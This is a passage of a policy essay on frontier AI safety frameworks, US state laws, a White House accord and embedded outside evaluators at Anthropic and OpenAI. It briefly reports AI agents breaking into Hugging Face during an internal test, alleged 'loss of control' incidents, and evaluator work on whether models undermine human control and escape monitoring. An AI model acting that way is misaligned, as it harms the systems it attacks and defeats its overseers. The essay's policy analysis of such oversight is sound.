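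Hochul's reason, given in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She did not say there that voluntary frameworks had made a strong law unnecessary. But the amendment that answered her concerns brought the law closer to California's, which leaves companies to supply most of the specifics. The frameworks may have affected New York indirectly, because once California had a law based on existing practice, a governor who wanted a lighter bill could copy it.

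The Illinois bill makes it harder to argue that nothing stricter could have passed. It included an audit requirement, and the state senate approved it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois legislators may have found it easier to agree because few leading developers are based there and two other states had acted first. Still, within months of New York's final law, they passed a requirement that New York's legislators had given up.

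### What developers wanted in 2026

By 2026 some developers supported binding rules. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while industry trade groups opposed it. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed blocking models whose safety lags behind their abilities.

These positions are hard to explain if companies publish frameworks only to avoid legislation. A leading developer might want a law because it already does most of what the law requires, so the burden would fall mainly on rivals that do less. It might also want to avoid fifty different state laws, or it might believe that the danger has grown. A company's support for audits of its own framework is weak evidence of which motive matters most, because the company still writes the framework. Amodei's proposal is better evidence because it would restrict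 every developer, including his own company, far more than the state laws do.

A company might also support a law to reduce its liability. Illinois legislators considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), under which a developer would not be liable for critical harms its model caused if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. If a careless but not reckless developer released a model that helped someone poison a city's water, the victims might lose their claim because the developer had published both documents.

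Such a bill would not only delay regulation but also let a published framework replace legal protection that people might already have had. The bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, later co-sponsored the audit law, which contains no such shield and states that it does not relieve developers of duties under other laws. The two bills show that a framework's effect depends heavily on whether a legislature holds the company to the text or treats it as a reason to require less of the company.

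### What legal force does to an aspiration

The kind of aspirations that Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen defend are not legal contracts, so a company can fall short, explain itself and try again. But once a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

A developer might usually test its models every three months but sometimes need four. If it promises tests every three months in its framework, a late test breaks the law in California, but if it promises only "regular" tests, the same late test probably doesn't. The developer can therefore lower its legal risk by using vaguer wording, without changing its conduct, and lose only some credibility with readers. In 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, it could report this as a small lapse in a voluntary policy. A company's lawyers would now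 want to review such a report before publication.

That creates a problem for the bargain the three authors propose, in which a company documents its failures in return for patience, because each documented failure may now also be evidence for the Attorney General. The law's ban on false statements means a company can't claim to have followed its framework when it knows it hasn't, but it can still say less. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the authorities, so a company that hides a breach risks being reported by its own staff.

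The fines are too small to explain much caution. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers, and a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A large developer would probably worry less about the penalty than about the lawsuit, which would bring unwelcome publicity and take up managers' time, and in which it might have to hand over internal documents.

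The ban on misleading statements leaves companies free to publish goals but discourages the other kind of aspirational talk, which describes an ideal as if the company had reached it. If a company says it aims to protect its models from state-backed thieves by 2028, missing that goal doesn't make the statement false. But a company that falsely says it already protects them may have broken the law, even if the claim never appeared in its framework. This seems a good result for anyone who wants ambitious but honest frameworks.

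Companies may respond by keeping the document they must legally follow short and cautious, and putting their ambitions in a roadmap or blog post that they openly describe as a goal. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly separates commitments from goals, though the company gave other reasons for doing so. Readers would lose little if companies still reported on their goals, but the state could enforce only the cautious document.

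Vagueness also helps companies when investors sue. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important, but American courts often dismiss claims based on vague or idealistic statements. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that such a code states a company's aspirations and does not imply that everyone meets them. A developer is therefore safer in court if it tells investors it "strives for the highest standards of safety" than if it gives them a specific number.

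### Whether frameworks have become vaguer

Some evidence suggests this incentive is already at work, but it has other explanations. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If the pledge had been part of a framework the state could enforce, keeping it would have been riskier than before. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the law passed, and he and the company gave detailed reasons unrelated to fines.

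xAI replaced firm promises with "may" in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law. It might have been preparing for a bill that was likely to pass, or it might simply have wanted more freedom. The fuller frameworks that several developers published before the legal deadlines aren't necessarily stricter either, since a company can cover all ten matters on California's list and qualify each answer.

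Researchers could test whether liability makes companies vaguer by comparing successive versions of each framework. They could start with SaferAI's 2025 scores, which already penalize hedged wording. If liability is the cause, wording should have softened after January 2026 more among developers that SB 53 covers than among those too small to be covered. If it softened about as much in both groups, competition or a change of fashion would be a better explanation.

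Vague wording can also decide whether the state wins a case. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. If Gallagher is right that the release lacked safeguards the company's framework required, OpenAI broke its own framework, which the law penalizes. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, not breaches of the framework, so a sincere misreading would not necessarily excuse the company. But the Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that Gallagher's reading is correct, and a company that drafts its own rules can make this difficult by wording them vaguely.

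Regulators have some ways to press companies to be more specific. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail." Auditors in Illinois could report that a company's framework is too unclear to judge whether the company complied, which would embarrass it. The European code goes furthest because it asks for measurable tiers.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, it commits each company to four things. The company must have robust internal controls for monitoring its models, give an internal team the power to carry out those controls, hire an external auditor to evaluate the controls and the team, and appoint an independent committee of its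 board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The accord goes further than the California and New York laws in asking for audits and a board committee. But no legislature passed it, it sets no penalties, and the companies choose their own auditors. Cato also points out that nobody has defined "robust" and that a new developer could decline to sign.

Some people argue that the accord still has a kind of legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and it has long taken action against companies that break the promises in their privacy policies. They say it could also act against a developer that publicly promises an audit and doesn't hold one. Making the promise would then create a new obligation for the company, which would fit Austin's idea that words can be a form of action.

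The argument works better for some commitments than for others. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not robust than that it never appointed a board committee. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is easier with a promise about people's private data than with one about a company's board. In a first case of this type, the company usually accepts an order about its future conduct and pays a fine only if it violates the order. Enforcement also depends on an administration that helped create the accord, and Cato worries that officials would have too much freedom to decide whom to punish and how.

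The accord is a current example of the pre-emption that critics of voluntary standards fear. Cato's analysts think the possibility of punishment might help by "quelling some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation", and note that some proposals in Congress take a similar approach. Critics would see calming those concerns as the problem, because members of Congress who think the accord has solved the matter have less reason to pass a law binding companies that haven't signed.

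Zhang and colleagues write that the state laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them, despite an executive order of December 2025. Legislators who wrote these laws have also sought voluntary action. Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, along with two other colleagues, called on developers to agree on a pace of development and let third parties verify it, according to Wiener's office. They stressed that such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

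### What a comparison without the frameworks would need to show

To show that the frameworks caused a harmful delay, a critic would need to estimate how likely a stricter law would have been without them, and how much later a light law like SB 53 would have come if developers had not already tried out its main requirements. The frameworks may have made a stricter law less likely and also brought a light one sooner.

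An invented calculation shows how the two estimates interact. Suppose that from 2025 to 2028 a strict law is worth 10 units of safety for each year it is in force, and a light law is worth 4. With the frameworks, California got a light law from 2026, worth 12 over the period. Without them, suppose there was a probability *p* of a strict law from the start, worth 40, and that otherwise a light law would have arrived only in 2028, worth 4. The expected value without the frameworks is then 40*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 36*p*, which exceeds 12 if *p* is above about 22 percent.

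With these numbers, the frameworks did more harm than good if SB 1047 had a one-in-three chance of becoming law without voluntary promises, but not if its chance was one in ten. If the light law would have come in 2026 anyway, the frameworks did no good in this comparison, and any positive *p* counts against them. The calculation leaves out any safety the frameworks produced directly, such as through Anthropic's classifiers, which would count in their favor.

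Records from the governors' offices would help estimate *p*. If Newsom's advisers told him in 2024 that voluntary commitments made the bill less urgent, the case that such commitments delayed binding rules would be much stronger. If their memos discussed only the bill's definitions and its effect on the state's economy, the lobbyists' references to the White House commitments probably made little difference.

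China's example shows that a government can regulate AI without waiting for companies to write safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese rules from August 2023 that require many providers of generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The rules came a month before Anthropic issued the first version of its policy and more than a year before seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. But the rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators now require frameworks for catastrophic risks. The Chinese government also has its own reasons for controlling the information people get from models, so its speed in regulating content is a poor guide to how quickly California would have acted on biological weapons.

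## Honest wording, outside scrutiny and the time available

State laws now require large developers to follow their safety frameworks, but the developers still write the frameworks themselves. Other people have to rely on these documents even when a company isn't sure it can do what it has written. The defense of aspirational talk is more convincing if the company is open about that doubt, outsiders can check what it does, and the company puts the missing safeguard in place before anyone needs it.

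### Does a promise have to be sincere?

Austin's student John Searle set out conditions for speech acts such as promises. The preparatory condition requires an appropriate context. The sincerity condition concerns the speaker's state of mind, so someone who promises to repay a loan must intend to repay it. The essential condition requires the speaker to accept an obligation to repay it. Searle called an utterance that fails such conditions "defective".

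Christensen and colleagues leave out the sincerity condition partly because a spokesperson's mind is hard to read, and partly because they think sincerity is, strictly speaking, irrelevant to whether a statement succeeds. The second reason is reasonable if one only wants to know what the statement brings about. A chief executive might announce a goal purely for publicity, and employees who believed her might achieve it anyway. An insincere promise can also bind the speaker, as when a borrower who never meant to repay a loan still owes the money.

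But the lender would have kept her money if she had known what the borrower intended. She must decide whether to rely on his promise before she can see its effects, so his sincerity matters a great deal.

A company's sincerity is hard to judge, because its chief executive may believe in a promise that its head of security considers impossible. A more practical test is whether the company had a plan, a budget and an internal estimate of success that matched its public wording. These leave records, although outsiders rarely see them.

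### Who relies on a safety commitment

An engineer may turn down other jobs to join a developer that has promised not to train models it can't secure. If the promise was never firm, she has spent years helping to build something she wanted to prevent. A bank may connect a model to its payment systems because the developer promised to test every update. If the bank had known the promise was only a hope, it could have run its own tests or kept a second supplier.

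A company that slows down because a competitor has promised to do the same may fall behind if the competitor breaks that promise. Anthropic's policy guards against this. According to GovAI, the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards at comparable cost, but only if it has strong evidence that the competitor is using them.

Lawmakers have fewer ways to protect themselves. If they postpone a bill because of a promise that turns out to be empty, they may not get another chance to pass it for years. The people who would suffer from the delay may never have heard of the promise.

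People could easily have relied too much on a recent promise from OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers found the program OpenAI announced in November much narrower than Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but noted that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning the stronger pledge.

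Critics could use the pledge to point out the kinds of access that employees have and the evaluators lack, and OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. So far this is what defenders of aspirational talk would predict, and it may yet lead to better access. But anyone who stopped asking for legally required inspections in September because the two companies had agreed to something similar relied on access that OpenAI hasn't provided. Altman could have avoided this by saying that he hoped to offer employee-like access but hadn't worked out the terms.

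### Promises, goals and forecasts

By calling a target a goal, as it does in its Roadmap, Anthropic warns readers not to count on it. This avoids deceiving them, but it may also make staff less likely to prioritize the target. A manager who is short of staff will usually put a promise ahead of a goal, and a colleague who needs her help can no longer argue that missing the target would break the company's word. Karnofsky's best example of a policy changing priorities, the work on classifiers, involved a requirement. Anthropic did meet its difficult red-teaming goal early, which shows that a goal can be enough, but nobody knows whether a promise would have led it to do so sooner.

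Even a "commitment" can leave it unclear what a company will do. GovAI points out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet the commitments it makes regardless of what its rivals do. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This clarification is honest, but it doesn't help readers predict when the company would pause. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so a state can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's better-known policy.

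A company could reduce the trade-off between honesty and motivation by publishing how likely it thinks it is to reach each goal. Anthropic did this loosely when it expressed "moderate confidence" about red-teaming, but a number would be easier to check. If a company published ten goals and gave itself a 70 percent chance of meeting each, it should expect to miss about three, so missing three would not be a sign of dishonesty. If the estimates were right and the goals were independent, the chance of missing eight or more would be only about 1 in 600, so a result that bad would suggest that the company had exaggerated its chances.

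In practice, the goals would depend on the same staff and budget, so several could fail together. One bad year would therefore be weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The company could also protect itself by publishing very low odds for a goal, but then readers would know not to rely on it, and critics could ask why the company wasn't trying harder.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, how the text has changed and whether the developer published test results with a new model. Researchers can also test a released model's safeguards by attacking it. Outsiders can't see how the company guards the model's weights, what its models do on internal systems, or whether a manager overruled an employee who wanted to delay a release.

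Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it tests models for signs that they work against their developers and wanted to become an embedded evaluator. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

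Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. An outside reviewer can read this material in confidence and publish conclusions. The public then has to trust the reviewer, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge itself.

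### Reviewers, auditors and employees

METR has been publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 report. The reviewers used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and they also had a draft of the company's internal review and its answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

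Revising a report doesn't necessarily make a model safer, but outsiders have also tested some of the safeguards directly. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by reading the company's policy.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can use a statement like this to judge whether to worry about what is missing.

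Version 3.0 of Anthropic's own policy initially required much less outside review. According to GovAI, a Risk Report needed outside review only if a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams and the company judged that it had significantly redacted the report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request other reviews. Separately, an outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which could reveal a late report but not a weak safeguard.

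Internal auditors are employees who check work they didn't do and, ideally, report to the board. They can see more than most outsiders and start at once, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. Letting an outside reviewer read their work, as Anthropic did with its draft internal review, makes it harder for managers to suppress criticism. The White House accord and, from 2028, the Illinois law also call for outside auditors.

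Employees may notice a problem before an auditor does. Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations and lets those with regular clearance read the unredacted Risk Reports. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break the policy. This is useful because an employee who isn't sure about a rule may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

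California's law protects certain employees who report violations to the authorities, but talking to a private evaluator doesn't count as such a report. The risk to employees who talk to evaluators became apparent in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal can silence people who don't know what they may say. A company that wants evaluators to learn from its staff should publish its rules on what staff may tell them.

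### The evaluators who moved in

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for an extended period. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which began in October. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo gives its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

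| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Control over findings | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
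| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The limits on talking to OpenAI's staff are stricter than the table suggests. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

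Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, but the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that there was a dispute but not that the monitoring was off.

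These evaluators mostly study models rather than whether a company complies with its framework. Apollo is examining whether training encouraged models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would detect it if they tried. METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Any of them might come across a broken commitment, but someone should also be responsible for checking the framework line by line. METR comes closer to this at Anthropic, where it can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models.

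Both developers choose their evaluators, and Reuters reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. A nonprofit can avoid them by using its own funds, but then it depends on donors and may not be able to afford enough staff.

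Researchers found that hardly anyone checked the results of carbon targets when the deadline arrived. Evaluators could solve this problem for AI safety commitments. But they can only report failures, so employees, customers or the authorities still have to make the company respond.

A state that sues OpenAI can demand documents the company could withhold from an outsider it had invited in, and a court can order the company to change its conduct. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the Attorney General's allegation, still unproven, that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

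### How long the public can wait

Christensen and colleagues accept that companies may change too slowly for people who expect them to comply at once. They also expect demands for action to grow as a target date approaches. But a capability threshold has no date, so a developer may find that its next model has crossed it before anyone has time to press for the missing safeguards.

The banks that launched the Equator Principles took about four years to start talking more like their critics. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. If OpenAI had built the safeguards only after years of criticism, the safeguards would have come too late for that release.

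An invented example shows how much the pace matters. Two developers start with the same gap between the safeguards they have published and those they use. The first halves its gap every two years and the second every three months. If *h* is the time it takes to halve the gap, the share remaining after time *t* is (½)^(*t*/*h*). After one year, 71 percent of the first developer's gap remains, but only 6 percent of the second's. After ten years, both gaps are nearly closed, and someone who judged the developers only then might conclude that patience had worked equally well in both cases.

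If risk is proportional to the open gap, the slower developer eventually adds as much total risk as it would by leaving the whole gap open for 2.9 years, compared with a little over four months for the faster developer.

This assumes that a gap of a given size remains equally dangerous. If more capable models double the danger of a given gap every year, the slower developer's risk rises by about 41 percent a year even as its gap shrinks, because 2 × 0.707 is about 1.41. A developer could therefore report steady progress toward its published standard while the public became less safe. The doubling is an invented figure that illustrates a real concern. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the previous few months, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and he believed that biological risks might soon follow.

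Some harms also can't be undone. A furniture maker that misses its target can buy certified wood next year, although this won't bring back the trees it has already used. Better security next year won't recover model weights that thieves have already copied, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. An honest explanation and a new deadline may be a good response to a missed goal, but they are of little use after a catastrophe.

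For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say the measures they want are more like fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes. Incident reports are more like fire escapes. California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Fast reports may limit the damage, but they can't replace a safeguard that should have been in place before the incident.

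A defender of aspirational talk can reply that an imperfect standard is better than none. In the example, the slower developer accumulates the equivalent of 2.2 years of full risk over the first four years, compared with four years for a developer that never improves. But the reply holds only if publishing the standard speeds up the improvement and doesn't reassure people who would otherwise have demanded more.

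The reply also leaves out the option of publishing a standard the developer doesn't yet meet and holding back the model until it does. The public can then be patient about the gap without bearing the risk of a release. Holding back a release isn't enough when the danger is theft or a model that misbehaves inside the company, because both can happen before release. In those cases the developer would have to delay training or internal use, which would burden it more and be harder for outsiders to verify.

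| Condition | What would show that a developer meets it | Where developers stand |
|---|---|---|
| Honest wording | It says which statements are promises and which are goals, and its stated confidence matches its results | Anthropic separates promises from goals, but OpenAI's evaluator program falls short of Altman's pledge |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent reviewers see internal evidence, compare it with the framework and publish what they find | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators on negotiated terms, mostly to study models and risks |
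| Enough time | Safeguards are working before the company trains, uses or releases a model that needs them | Anthropic had its classifiers ready for Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI tightened its internal controls only after the Hugging Face break-in |
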